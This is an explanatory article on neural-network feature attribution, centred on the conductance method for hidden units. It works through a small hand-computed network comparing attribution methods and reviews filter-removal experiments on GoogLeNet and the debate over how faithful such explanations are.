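# Conductance and feature attribution in neural networks, and how far they are faithful

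## What feature attribution does and what makes it faithful

Feature attribution explains one decision of a neural network at a time. If an image classifier labels a photograph "meerkat", a feature-attribution method gives each pixel a score for its contribution to that label. The score is positive if the pixel counted towards "meerkat", negative if it counted against, and near zero if it made no difference. An attribution map shows these scores as a heatmap over the photograph. In a text, the features are words or the word fragments (tokens) that language models take as input.

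*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced conductance, a method from Google that extends attribution from the pixels to the units inside the network. The paper used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, such as "meerkat". Even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 input values, three for each pixel, and each value gets an attribution (*Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision*, 2022). Because this is too many numbers to read, the attributions are usually shown as a picture.

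### What the methods work on

For attribution, a network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs one score per label. A last step, the softmax, normalises the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Attribution methods often work on the score just before that step, the logit. Because the probabilities have a fixed total, the probability of "meerkat" can rise only because the score for "mongoose" fell, so an explanation of the probability would mix effects on the two scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, takes the logit as the quantity to explain, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for their image classifier.

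The gradient gives, for each input value, the rate at which the logit would change if that value moved a tiny amount and all the others stayed fixed. Computing it takes little compute, because one backward pass, which training already requires, yields the rates for all input values. But the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss features that matter. As a meerkat's face emerges from a black picture, the logit may climb steeply and then level off well before the picture reaches full brightness. The gradient for the face is then close to zero at the full photograph, even though the face accounts for most of the logit's rise. This is called saturation, and many later methods were designed to get around it.

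An image network has layers of hidden units between the pixels and the logits, and each unit is one computed value. The units are grouped into filters. A filter applies the same weights at every position, so it responds to the same pattern anywhere in the picture. Dhamdhere and colleagues counted 5,484 filters in their network. One in a late layer, number 757, had high conductance for meerkats and also for the titi, a small monkey. We can therefore ask which filters the credit for a label passed through, as well as which pixels led to the label. Conductance is an attempt to answer both questions with one calculation.

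A feature's contribution is always measured relative to something. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the idea that people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. A network has no built-in notion of an absent pixel, so someone has to choose an input, called the baseline, to represent absence. The baseline is commonly a black image for photographs and, for text, an all-zero vector in place of the numbers that represent each word.

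The choice of baseline changes the attribution. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, Integrated Gradients (the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, which conductance extends) gives each input half the credit. If the first input is 1 in the baseline and the second is 0, the second gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, because they measure changes from different starting points. The effect is easier to miss with photographs. The dark patches round a meerkat's eyes barely differ from a black baseline, so a method that measures change from black gives those pixels little credit, however much the network relies on them.

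Ablation directly measures the effect of a feature or hidden unit by setting it to a neutral value, running the network again and recording how the logit changes. A pixel might be set to black or grey, while a filter's output is usually set to zero. Ablation can produce its own attributions, and it is also the most common way to check those of other methods.

### The families of method

The earliest methods for deep networks take the gradient of the logit at the photograph, sometimes multiplied by the pixel values. Path methods add up the gradients at a series of images between the baseline and the input. Integrated Gradients uses images along the straight line between the two. Propagation rules, such as those of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT, distribute the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. A Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is the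 average effect of switching a feature on when features are switched on one at a time, taken over every possible order. Perturbation methods alter many copies of the input and record the score for each. Some, such as LIME, then fit a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network near this input, and use its coefficients as the attributions.

Attribution methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. A plain gradient needs one backward pass, while Sundararajan and colleagues say Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calls. Computing exact Shapley values for an image of 100 by 100 pixels means averaging over every ordering of the pixels. The number of orderings is the factorial of 10,000, so researchers have to estimate the values by sampling.

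Attribution methods also differ in the results they give. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the features in the same order. Which features look important therefore depends, to a fair degree, on the method chosen.

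### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. Most people shown several maps of the same meerkat will prefer the one that looks right, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this preference measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Suppose the network has learned that meerkats tend to stand on sand, and relies on the sand more than on the animal. A faithful map would then highlight the sand and look wrong to people, who would find an unfaithful map that traced the animal more convincing.

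It's easy to mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, explains a prediction by Google's Inception network, which mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The paper traces the mistake to the fretboard, describes what the network picks up on as "quite natural to humans", and concludes that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier. The network may well have used the fretboard, but people who find this natural are relying on their knowledge of guitars, since they know almost nothing about Inception's inner workings.

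How much faithfulness matters depends on who relies on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this case, because an obviously bad one would at least make the judge suspicious.

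Checking that explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users prefer the explanations that highlight words, so they trust the model more when it is right and do better at their task. The highlights are still unfaithful, because the system chooses them without regard to how the model decides.

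From this they draw two rules for testing faithfulness. Human judges should not rate it, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human annotations should not serve as the correct answer, because they record what a model *should* use. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a test that draws a box around the object and measures how much of the attribution falls inside. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also credited pixels on the leaf. The box test counts that against the method, even if the network does use the leaf.

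Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so for any method a determined critic will find some input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, on which models and tasks, and in which region of the possible inputs. This seems right, but it makes the question harder to answer, because neither a single counterexample nor a single success can settle it. They leave open how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

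### Agreement and validity

It is hard to test whether an attribution "reflects the reasoning process" of a network, partly because there is no settled account of what that process is. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) replaces this criterion with two testable conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement requires the attribution scores to predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model or its input. Validity requires those interventions to be of a kind that the model's training covered.

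Suppose the attributions on the meerkat's face add up to 3 units of the logit. The scores agree with the intervention of replacing the face with the baseline if the logit then falls by about 3, but not if it falls by 0.5. However, if the network was never trained on photographs with a black hole in the middle, the logit may fall because the hole is unusual and not because the face is gone. The intervention then lacks validity, and neither result reveals much about the attribution.

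On this account, the two main groups of methods have opposite weaknesses. Gradient methods may fail agreement, because the slope at one point gives the effect of removing a feature only where the function is close to a straight line. Perturbation methods use zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks, and may fail validity because these are unlike the data the model was trained on. Either kind of method can still succeed on a given model, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

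Madsen and colleagues class Integrated Gradients as a gradient method, but the criticism of those methods needs qualifying here. The scores from Integrated Gradients add up exactly to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Their sum therefore equals the effect of replacing the whole photograph with the baseline. Completeness doesn't guarantee that the scores for the face add up to the effect of removing only the face, which is the kind of effect people usually want to know about.

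The definition comes from Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs, who have a rival product. They propose building interpretability into training instead of explaining finished networks. Their Steerling-8B is a language model with about eight billion parameters. Its training constantly replaces tokens with a mask, so inputs with missing tokens resemble its training data, and masking a token is a valid intervention by design. The model also has a layer of human-readable concepts just before the output. The contributions of these concepts, plus an unexplained remainder, add up exactly to the logit.

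Their own input attribution is a form of ablation that scores a token by how much the logit falls when the mask replaces it. The scores therefore agree by definition with the effect of masking one token, but their sum need not match the effect of masking two. In the model that multiplies two inputs, setting either input to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0, so each input scores 1. Adding the scores predicts a fall of 2 when both inputs are set to 0, but the actual fall is 1. Training on masked inputs fixes validity but does not solve this problem. Agreement always depends on which interventions the scores are meant to predict.

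Guide Labs' definition favours its own model, but the concern behind validity is older. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a score may drop after someone alters pixels because the network has never seen anything like the altered image. Guide Labs' stake in the definition is a better reason to treat validity as a matter of degree than to dismiss it. As a strict requirement, validity would rule out nearly every ablation test on an ordinary image classifier, including tests that turned out to be informative.

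### Why there is usually no answer key

There is usually no correct attribution map to compare a given map with. ImageNet gives the correct label for each photograph, but neither it nor any other source records why a particular network chose that label. The network's weights can all be inspected, but for a network of realistic size nobody can work out from them which pixels should get the credit.

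If the meerkat map highlights a patch of empty sky, the network may have picked up some odd regularity in where meerkats stand, or it may ignore the sky and the attribution method may be wrong. The map looks the same in both cases. Dhamdhere and colleagues call it "notoriously hard" to tell strange model behaviour from a bad technique, and say that the problem affects the whole literature on attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished errors in the method from odd behaviour by the model or side effects of altering the image. They therefore designed Integrated Gradients from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method ought to have.

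Researchers have no record of which features a network actually used, so they test attributions in other ways. Ablation removes the features or hidden units with the highest scores and checks whether the output changes to match, though this can create inputs unlike any in training. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes afterwards cannot have depended much on that learning. Researchers can also plant a feature, such as a watermark, and control whether it helps the network in training, which gives them a known answer to check attributions against. Proofs establish what a method must or cannot do on every network that meets the stated assumptions, but they may not show how well it works on a particular network.

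## Conductance and other methods computed on one small network

A network small enough to work out by hand has no hidden workings, so anyone can check what each attribution method does with it. The network in this section has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units, a and b:

- a = x1 + x2
- b = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- F = min(a, 1) − 0.5b

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. F is the output to explain. The input is x1 = 2, x2 = 1, and the baseline is (0, 0), where a, b and F are all 0. At the input, a is 3 and b is 1, so F = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is the amount an attribution has to divide.

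Increasing hidden unit a raises the output until a reaches 1, after which further increases have no effect. Increasing hidden unit b always lowers the output. Both inputs raise a, but x1 also raises b, while x2 lowers it. Increasing x2 can therefore only raise the output, but increasing x1 raises it through a and lowers it through b.

### Credit for the inputs

The simplest gradient method multiplies each input by its gradient:

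xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

At the input (2, 1), unit a is far above its ceiling of 1, so only unit b affects the gradient. The gradients are −0.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, and gradient times input gives (−1, 0.5). These scores add up to −0.5, although the output is 0.5, because they leave out everything unit a contributed before it saturated.

Sundararajan and colleagues based their sensitivity axiom on this failure. The axiom requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Their counterexample for gradients is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals min(x, 1) and so saturates just as the ceiling on a does.

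Integrated Gradients (IG) avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the small network, the line passes through the points (2α, α), where a = 3α and b = α, so a reaches its ceiling a third of the way along. The gradient for x1 is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on the first third of the line and −0.5 on the rest. Its average is −1/6, and multiplying by x1 = 2 gives a score of −1/3. The gradient for x2 is 1.5 on the first third and 0.5 on the rest. Its average is 5/6, and multiplying by x2 = 1 gives a score of 5/6. The two scores add up to 0.5.

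In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Between 20 and 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, but Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the output and adding points if the two differ. Completeness is therefore a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the straight line was a sensible choice.

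Shapley values switch the inputs on one at a time. The formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of features, v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain feature i. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. If absent inputs take their baseline value, the small network has v = 0 with neither input, 0 with x1 alone, 1 with x2 alone and 0.5 with both. Switching on x1 changes the output by 0 if x1 comes first and by −0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, −1/4. For x2 the changes are 1 and 0.5, so its Shapley value is 3/4.

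IG and Shapley values both divide the full 0.5 between the inputs, but they disagree on the split because they take different routes from baseline to input. IG raises both inputs together, so they share credit for the increase in a in proportion to their size, two to one. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input comes first brings a to its maximum and gets all the credit for the increase. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. IG gives all the credit to x1, the input that limits the output, while Shapley values give each input half. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right because the function doesn't determine which route to use.

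Ablating one input at a time gives different numbers again. Setting x1 to 0 raises the output from 0.5 to 1, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it to 0, so the effects of the two inputs are −0.5 and 0.5, which add up to zero.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1/3 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | −1/4 | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | −1/3 | 5/6 | 0.5 |
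| Ablation, one input at a time | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

SHAP, a family of methods by Lundberg and Lee, estimates Shapley values when there are too many features for an exact calculation, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above about 20. Its best-known general version, KernelSHAP, runs the model on many masked copies of the input and fits a linear model to the results:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢzᵢ

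Each zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee found weights for the masked copies that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values, provided the fit includes every possible mask. On the small network, the fit must be exact when both inputs are absent and when both are present, so φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 0.5. Among the pairs (φ₁, φ₂) that satisfy this, the Shapley values (−1/4, 3/4) are closest to (0, 1), the outputs for x1 alone and x2 alone.

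LIME fits the same kind of linear model, but it weights the altered copies by how close they are to the original input, so its coefficients may not equal the Shapley values or add up to the change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that LIME's samples are not guaranteed to reach beyond the flat part of the function. If they don't, LIME can miss a saturated feature, just as the gradient does.

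DeepLIFT avoids flat regions by taking one large step. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, records how much each unit changed, and passes credit backwards in proportion to those changes. Its Rescale rule handles a nonlinear operation by replacing the gradient with a ratio:

multiplier = change in the operation's output / change in its input

The ceiling's input rises by 3 and its output rises by 1, so its multiplier is 1/3. The ReLU's input and output both rise by 1, so its multiplier is 1. The score for x1 is 2 × (1/3 − 0.5) = −1/3, and the score for x2 is 1 × (1/3 + 0.5) = 5/6. Both scores match IG because each nonlinear operation in this network acts directly on a weighted sum of the inputs. That sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so the operation's average gradient equals the total change in its output divided by the total change in its input. When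 one nonlinear operation feeds another, the two methods can give different scores.

A small rewrite of the network shows this. Suppose the inputs can't be negative, as with the brightness of a pixel. Capping x1 at 1 before adding it to x2 then doesn't change the output, because min(min(x1, 1) + x2, 1) always equals min(x1 + x2, 1). IG still gives (−1/3, 5/6), since it depends only on the gradients of the function. But x1 now passes through two ceilings, each with a multiplier of 1/2, while x2 passes through one, so DeepLIFT's scores become (−1/2, 1).

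DeepLIFT lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that SHAP has this property, while DeepLIFT and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation don't. This is a practical concern because training from different starting points can produce different weights for the same function, and the explanations would then differ even though the behaviour is the same. DeepLIFT is faster than IG because it doesn't need a series of points along a path. It also has a second rule, RevealCancel, for some cases in which both the Rescale rule and IG go wrong.

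Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, called relevance. LRP divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, roughly in proportion to how much each contributed to its value, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation, so the input scores add up to the output. Conservation fixes only the total, so there are several versions of LRP that split relevance differently at each unit. One of them, LRP-ε, reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks without constant terms, as Sarpong and Commey note in their survey.

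### Credit for the hidden units

All of these scores are for x1 and x2. For the hidden units, the crudest measure of importance is activation, the value a unit takes, which is 3 for a and 1 for b. Activation can't show that b lowers the output, because a ReLU unit's value is never negative. It also doesn't depend on whether the rest of the network uses the unit. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) kept only some of the units in one layer of an image classifier. They could match the full network at recognising a class with as few as 1% of the units when they chose them by a gradient-based measure, but needed at least half when they chose them by activation.

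Multiplying the activation by the gradient, y × ∂F/∂y for a unit y, brings in the rest of the network. The scores are 0 for a and −0.5 for b. The sign for b is now right, but a gets nothing because it is saturated at the input. The same formula can also give far too much credit. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit y = x followed by max(y − 1, 0). If x is 1.1, the output is only 0.1, yet the unit scores 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. (The paper puts x just below 1, where the gradient is 0 and the example doesn't work.)

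Leino and colleagues' own measure, internal influence, averages the gradient over a set of inputs. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the version that averages along IG's straight line:

IntInfʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂y dα

The gradient for a is 1 on the first third of the line and 0 afterwards, so a scores 1/3, while b scores −0.5. This avoids the saturation problem, but the score is only the average change in the output per unit of change in a. It doesn't reflect how far a unit moved (a rose by 3) or in which direction. If a network computes y = −x and then outputs y, the output at x = 1 is −1, but the internal influence of y is +1.

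Leino and colleagues' measure lets the user choose the set of inputs, such as all photographs of one class, and the quantity to explain, such as the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". They didn't intend it to divide one output among the units. An average rate is a reasonable measure of which units the network is sensitive to across a class, but a poor measure of how much each unit contributed to one output.

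Conductance multiplies the same gradient by a second one, the gradient of the unit with respect to each input, and weights the product by how far that input moved:

Condʸ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

Both gradients are evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′). The gradient of the output with respect to a averages 1/3 along the path, and the gradient of a with respect to each input is 1. The inputs change by 2 and 1, so the conductance of a is 1/3 × (2 + 1) = 1. The conductance of b is −0.5 × (2 − 1) = −0.5. The two conductances add up to the output, 0.5.

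| Measure | a | b | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Internal influence | 1/3 | −0.5 | −1/6 |
| Conductance | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

These conductances also match each unit's effect on the output. Setting a to 0 lowers F by 1, and setting b to 0 raises it by 0.5. Conductance and effect don't always match, but they do here because F is a function of a plus a function of b, so neither unit's effect depends on the other.

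### How conductance follows from Integrated Gradients

Conductance comes straight out of the formula for IG. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum over the units of a hidden layer:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σ_y ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ

Substituting this sum into the IG formula splits each input's attribution into one part per hidden unit:

IGᵢ(x) = Σ_y Condᵢʸ(x), where Condᵢʸ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

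Condᵢʸ is the part of input i's credit that passes through unit y. Adding these parts over the inputs gives the total conductance of the unit. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, set out the relation in this way, with IG and conductance as sums over the same quantities in two directions. For the small network there are four of them:

| | Through a | Through b | Total (IG) |
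| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| x2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Total (conductance) | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The top row shows that x1 contributes +2/3 through a and −1 through b. These contributions mostly cancel, so IG gives x1 a score of −1/3, which makes it look like a fairly unimportant input that counts slightly against the output. Similarly, in an attribution map of a photograph, a patch with a score near zero may be one that the network ignores, or one that counts strongly for the label through some filters and strongly against it through others. A filter's conductance is the sum over all its units, either in total or for each pixel separately.

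The four-part table also helps explain an instability in IG. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that on networks with ReLU or max operations, a tiny change in the input can produce a disproportionately large change in the attributions. The small network does this near the input (1, 1). At (0.99, 1), unit b is off along the whole line from the baseline, and IG gives each input about 1/2. At (1.01, 1), unit b is on along the whole line, and the scores jump to about 0 and 1, although the output has fallen by only 0.005. The jump comes entirely from b, which, once on, contributes about −1/2 to x1's score and +1/2 to x2's. These contributions nearly cancel, so the conductance of b itself barely changes even though the input scores change a lot.

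### A cheaper way to compute it

Computing conductance directly from its definition takes a lot of computation, because it requires the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Lundstrom and colleagues suspect that the difficulty arises because standard software is built to find the gradient of one output with respect to many inputs, not the gradients of many hidden units at once. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their own implementation scaled badly and limited one of their studies to 100 images.

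Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed most of this cost with one observation. Along the straight line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which input i changes with α. The sum over the inputs is therefore the chain rule for the hidden unit's own rate of change:

Σᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = dy/dα

Putting this into the definition of total conductance leaves

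Condʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

The formula no longer contains the inputs, only the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, multiplied by the change in the unit's value at each step of the input along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues had already defined the same formula for inputs as path-integrated gradients, which generalises IG from the straight line to any path. Total conductance is path-integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer, along the path of values that the layer takes while the input moves in a straight line.

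The calculation for a whole layer runs as follows:

1. Choose a baseline x′ and a number of steps n.
2. Run the network on the n + 1 evenly spaced inputs from x′ to x, and store the value of every unit in the layer each time.
3. At each input after the first, run one backward pass from the output to the layer, which gives ∂F/∂y for all its units at once.
4. Multiply each unit's gradient by the change in its value since the previous input.
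5. Add up these products for each unit, and for a filter add up the results of its units.
6. Compare the total for the layer with F(x) − F(x′), and increase n if they are too far apart.

With ten steps on the small network, a rises by 0.3 at each step. Its gradient is 1 at the first three inputs after the baseline and 0 from then on, which gives a conductance of 0.9 instead of 1. The conductance of b is exactly −0.5, so the total is 0.4. The check in step 6 therefore shows an error of 0.1, which comes entirely from the step where a crosses its ceiling. With 100 steps, the total is 0.49.

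Shrikumar and colleagues still found DeepLIFT much faster than their form of conductance. On a handwritten-digit classifier, DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds and conductance took 564 seconds with ten steps, though they say better batching would have reduced conductance's time. On the small network, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the hidden units the same scores as conductance, 1 and −0.5.

The form that takes less computation gives only the totals for the hidden units. It can't show that x1 contributes 2/3 through a, because its formula no longer includes the inputs. In the 2019 version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues call this a significant disadvantage, since they use the breakdown by pixel to work out what a filter responds to. The original definition can still give the breakdown for a single unit. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, uses that definition. At each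 point, it multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to the chosen unit by the gradient of that unit with respect to every input. By default it uses a baseline of zeros and 50 steps.

Lundstrom and colleagues offer a compromise for finding which units are responsible for one region of an attribution map. At each point along the line, their method moves only the pixels in that region by a small step, records how much each hidden unit changes, and multiplies the change by the unit's gradient. This gives the credit that flows from the region through each unit in the layer, without computing a separate gradient for each pair of pixel and unit.

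### What the mathematics guarantees

Completeness takes two lines to prove from the cheaper form. The sum runs over all the units of one layer:

Σ_y Condʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ Σ_y ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

= ∫₀¹ dF/dα dα = F(x) − F(x′)

The second line uses the chain rule and then the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof assumes that every path from the input to the output passes through the layer. If some connections bypass the layer, its conductances leave out the credit carried by those connections and do not add up to the total. Completeness applies to each layer separately, so adding conductances from different layers would count the same credit more than once.

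Dhamdhere and colleagues state two further properties of conductance. By linearity, if the output is a weighted sum p × y1 + q × y2 of two hidden units, their conductances are p times the change in y1 and q times the change in y2. By insensitivity, a unit has zero conductance if varying it never changes the output, or if varying the inputs never changes the unit.

Conductance inherits implementation invariance from IG only in part. Shrikumar and colleagues list it among the inherited benefits, and a unit's conductance doesn't depend on how the network computes that unit from the inputs, or the output from the layer. But two networks that compute the same function may have entirely different hidden units, and then they have no matching conductances to compare.

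None of these properties makes conductance the only way to divide the credit, and in 2018 Dhamdhere and colleagues said they had no proof that it was. They defended their definition as "mathematically natural" and otherwise relied on comparisons with other measures, including experiments that removed units. In the 2019 version, they proved that any method for hidden units that satisfies linearity, insensitivity and completeness must be a path method or a weighted combination of several, although their proof covers only functions on a bounded grid of discrete values. The proof does not determine which path through the hidden layer to use.

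The obvious alternative is to ignore the layers below and draw a straight line through the hidden layer itself. Dhamdhere and colleagues argue against this with an axiom they call partition consistency. If one group of hidden units depends only on one group of inputs, and the other hidden units and inputs pair off in the same way, then matching groups should receive the same total credit. Their example is the product x1 × x2, computed through the units y1 = x1² and y2 = x2 as √y1 × y2. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, IG gives x1 a score of 1/2, so y1, which depends on x1 alone, should also get 1/2. Conductance gives it 1/2. A straight line through the hidden layer gives it 1/3. (The paper prints 2/3 after dropping a factor of one half, but the argument survives the slip.)

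This rules out any single path chosen without regard to the layers below. It doesn't show that conductance is the only possible method, because partition consistency constrains only networks whose units and inputs pair off in this way. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that proving uniqueness would require another axiom.

Sundararajan and colleagues supported IG with two claims. The first was that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the rule that an input with no effect gets no credit. The second was that IG is the only path method that always treats symmetric inputs alike. The first claim relied on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks as it stands. It assumes that costs never fall as demands rise, whereas a network's output can rise or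 fall as its inputs increase, and this allows paths that double back on themselves.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no input may get a negative score if moving the inputs towards their final values never lowers the output. This repair is of little use for conductance because the axiom excludes paths that double back. The path through the hidden layer often doubles back, since a hidden unit's value can rise and then fall while the input moves steadily along its line.

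On the small network, the output is a function of a plus a function of b, so the totals for a and b don't depend on the path. Every path through the hidden layer from (0, 0) to (3, 1) gives them 1 and −0.5. The breakdown by input does depend on the path. Conductance gives x1 a credit of 2/3 through a and −1 through b. Shapley values, which switch on the inputs one at a time and average over both orders, give it 1/2 and −3/4. Both breakdowns add up to the same output and give the hidden units the same totals, and both satisfy completeness, linearity and insensitivity.

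## Removing hidden units from an image classifier and a sentiment classifier

Several ways of dividing an output among hidden units satisfy the axioms, so the case for conductance also depends on how it performs on real networks. The first evidence came from a 2018 preprint, in which Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters from an image classifier and a sentiment classifier to check whether removing those with the highest conductance changed the output most. For the image classifier, they also checked whether a few high-conductance filters were enough to recognise a class.

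### Removing filters from GoogLeNet

The image classifier was GoogLeNet, an early version of Google's Inception network. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, Dhamdhere and colleagues computed the conductance of the filters in nine layers, using the logit of the network's top label, and selected the ten filters with the highest conductance. They switched off these ten one at a time and recorded how far the logit fell. They switched off a filter by setting its bias (the constant it adds to its weighted sum of inputs) to minus infinity, which made its output 0 everywhere in the photograph.

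If conductance measures importance, removing filters with higher conductance should cause larger falls. The preprint reports the Pearson correlation between each method's scores and the falls, which is 1 if they lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if they lie on a falling line. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for internal influence, 0.07 for activation and 0.92 for gradient times activation. Internal influence averages the gradient along the path but ignores how far the filter's value moved.

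These four correlations are not fully comparable because they come from different sets of filters. Dhamdhere and colleagues seem to have tested each measure on its own ten highest-scoring filters. A correlation also ignores scale, so it could still be 1 if every conductance were twice as large as it should be.

A second experiment removed filters until the network changed its label. When the filters were ranked by conductance, this took an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484. Only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When the filters were ranked by internal influence, removing the top ten changed the label for only five photographs.

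That is a big gap, but the preprint gives no figure for gradient times activation, which had just done better than conductance, or for filters chosen at random. It also doesn't report the new labels. ImageNet has many labels for similar things, such as breeds of dog, and a small fall in one logit may change the network's prediction from one breed to another.

Internal influence did much better when Leino and colleagues, who proposed it, tested it. They switched off units in one layer of VGG16, another image classifier, in order of influence, and the score for the predicted class dropped steeply. The results may differ because they compared units within a single layer, whereas Dhamdhere and colleagues ranked filters across nine. Typical values differ from layer to layer, so a measure that ignores the size of those values may rank filters badly across layers.

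Dhamdhere and colleagues also looked at what the important filters respond to. One had high conductance for glare in several photographs with different labels, and another for red regions. They later suggested labelling every filter by hand, which could produce explanations such as "about 20% was because of the glare". The removal experiments can show that a filter matters to a prediction, but they don't support a name like "glare", which comes from a person looking at a few pictures.

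### Recognising a class from a few filters

Dhamdhere and colleagues next tested the measures on whole classes. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: dog breeds, water vessels and two random sets. For each measure, they added up each filter's scores over about 30 training photographs per label and kept the few filters that scored highest for any label. They then trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone and tested it on about 20 other photographs per label. Guessing would get about 20% right.

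| Accuracy over all four sets (%) | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

Conductance came first every time. Its lead over gradient times activation was about 12 points with five filters and about 3 points with 20.

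The test sets were small. The percentages for the two sets reported separately are consistent with totals of 82 and 84 photographs, so one photograph changes a percentage by about 1.2 points. On the water vessels, conductance beat internal influence by three photographs with five filters and lost by one with 15. On a random set (matchstick, meerkat, ruffed grouse, cheeseburger and toaster), conductance with five filters beat gradient times activation by 17 photographs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

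This is better evidence that conductance finds informative filters than that it finds the filters GoogLeNet used. The linear classifier is a new model and can use any information the selected filters carry. A filter that responds to sand helps it identify meerkats whether or not GoogLeNet relied on sand.

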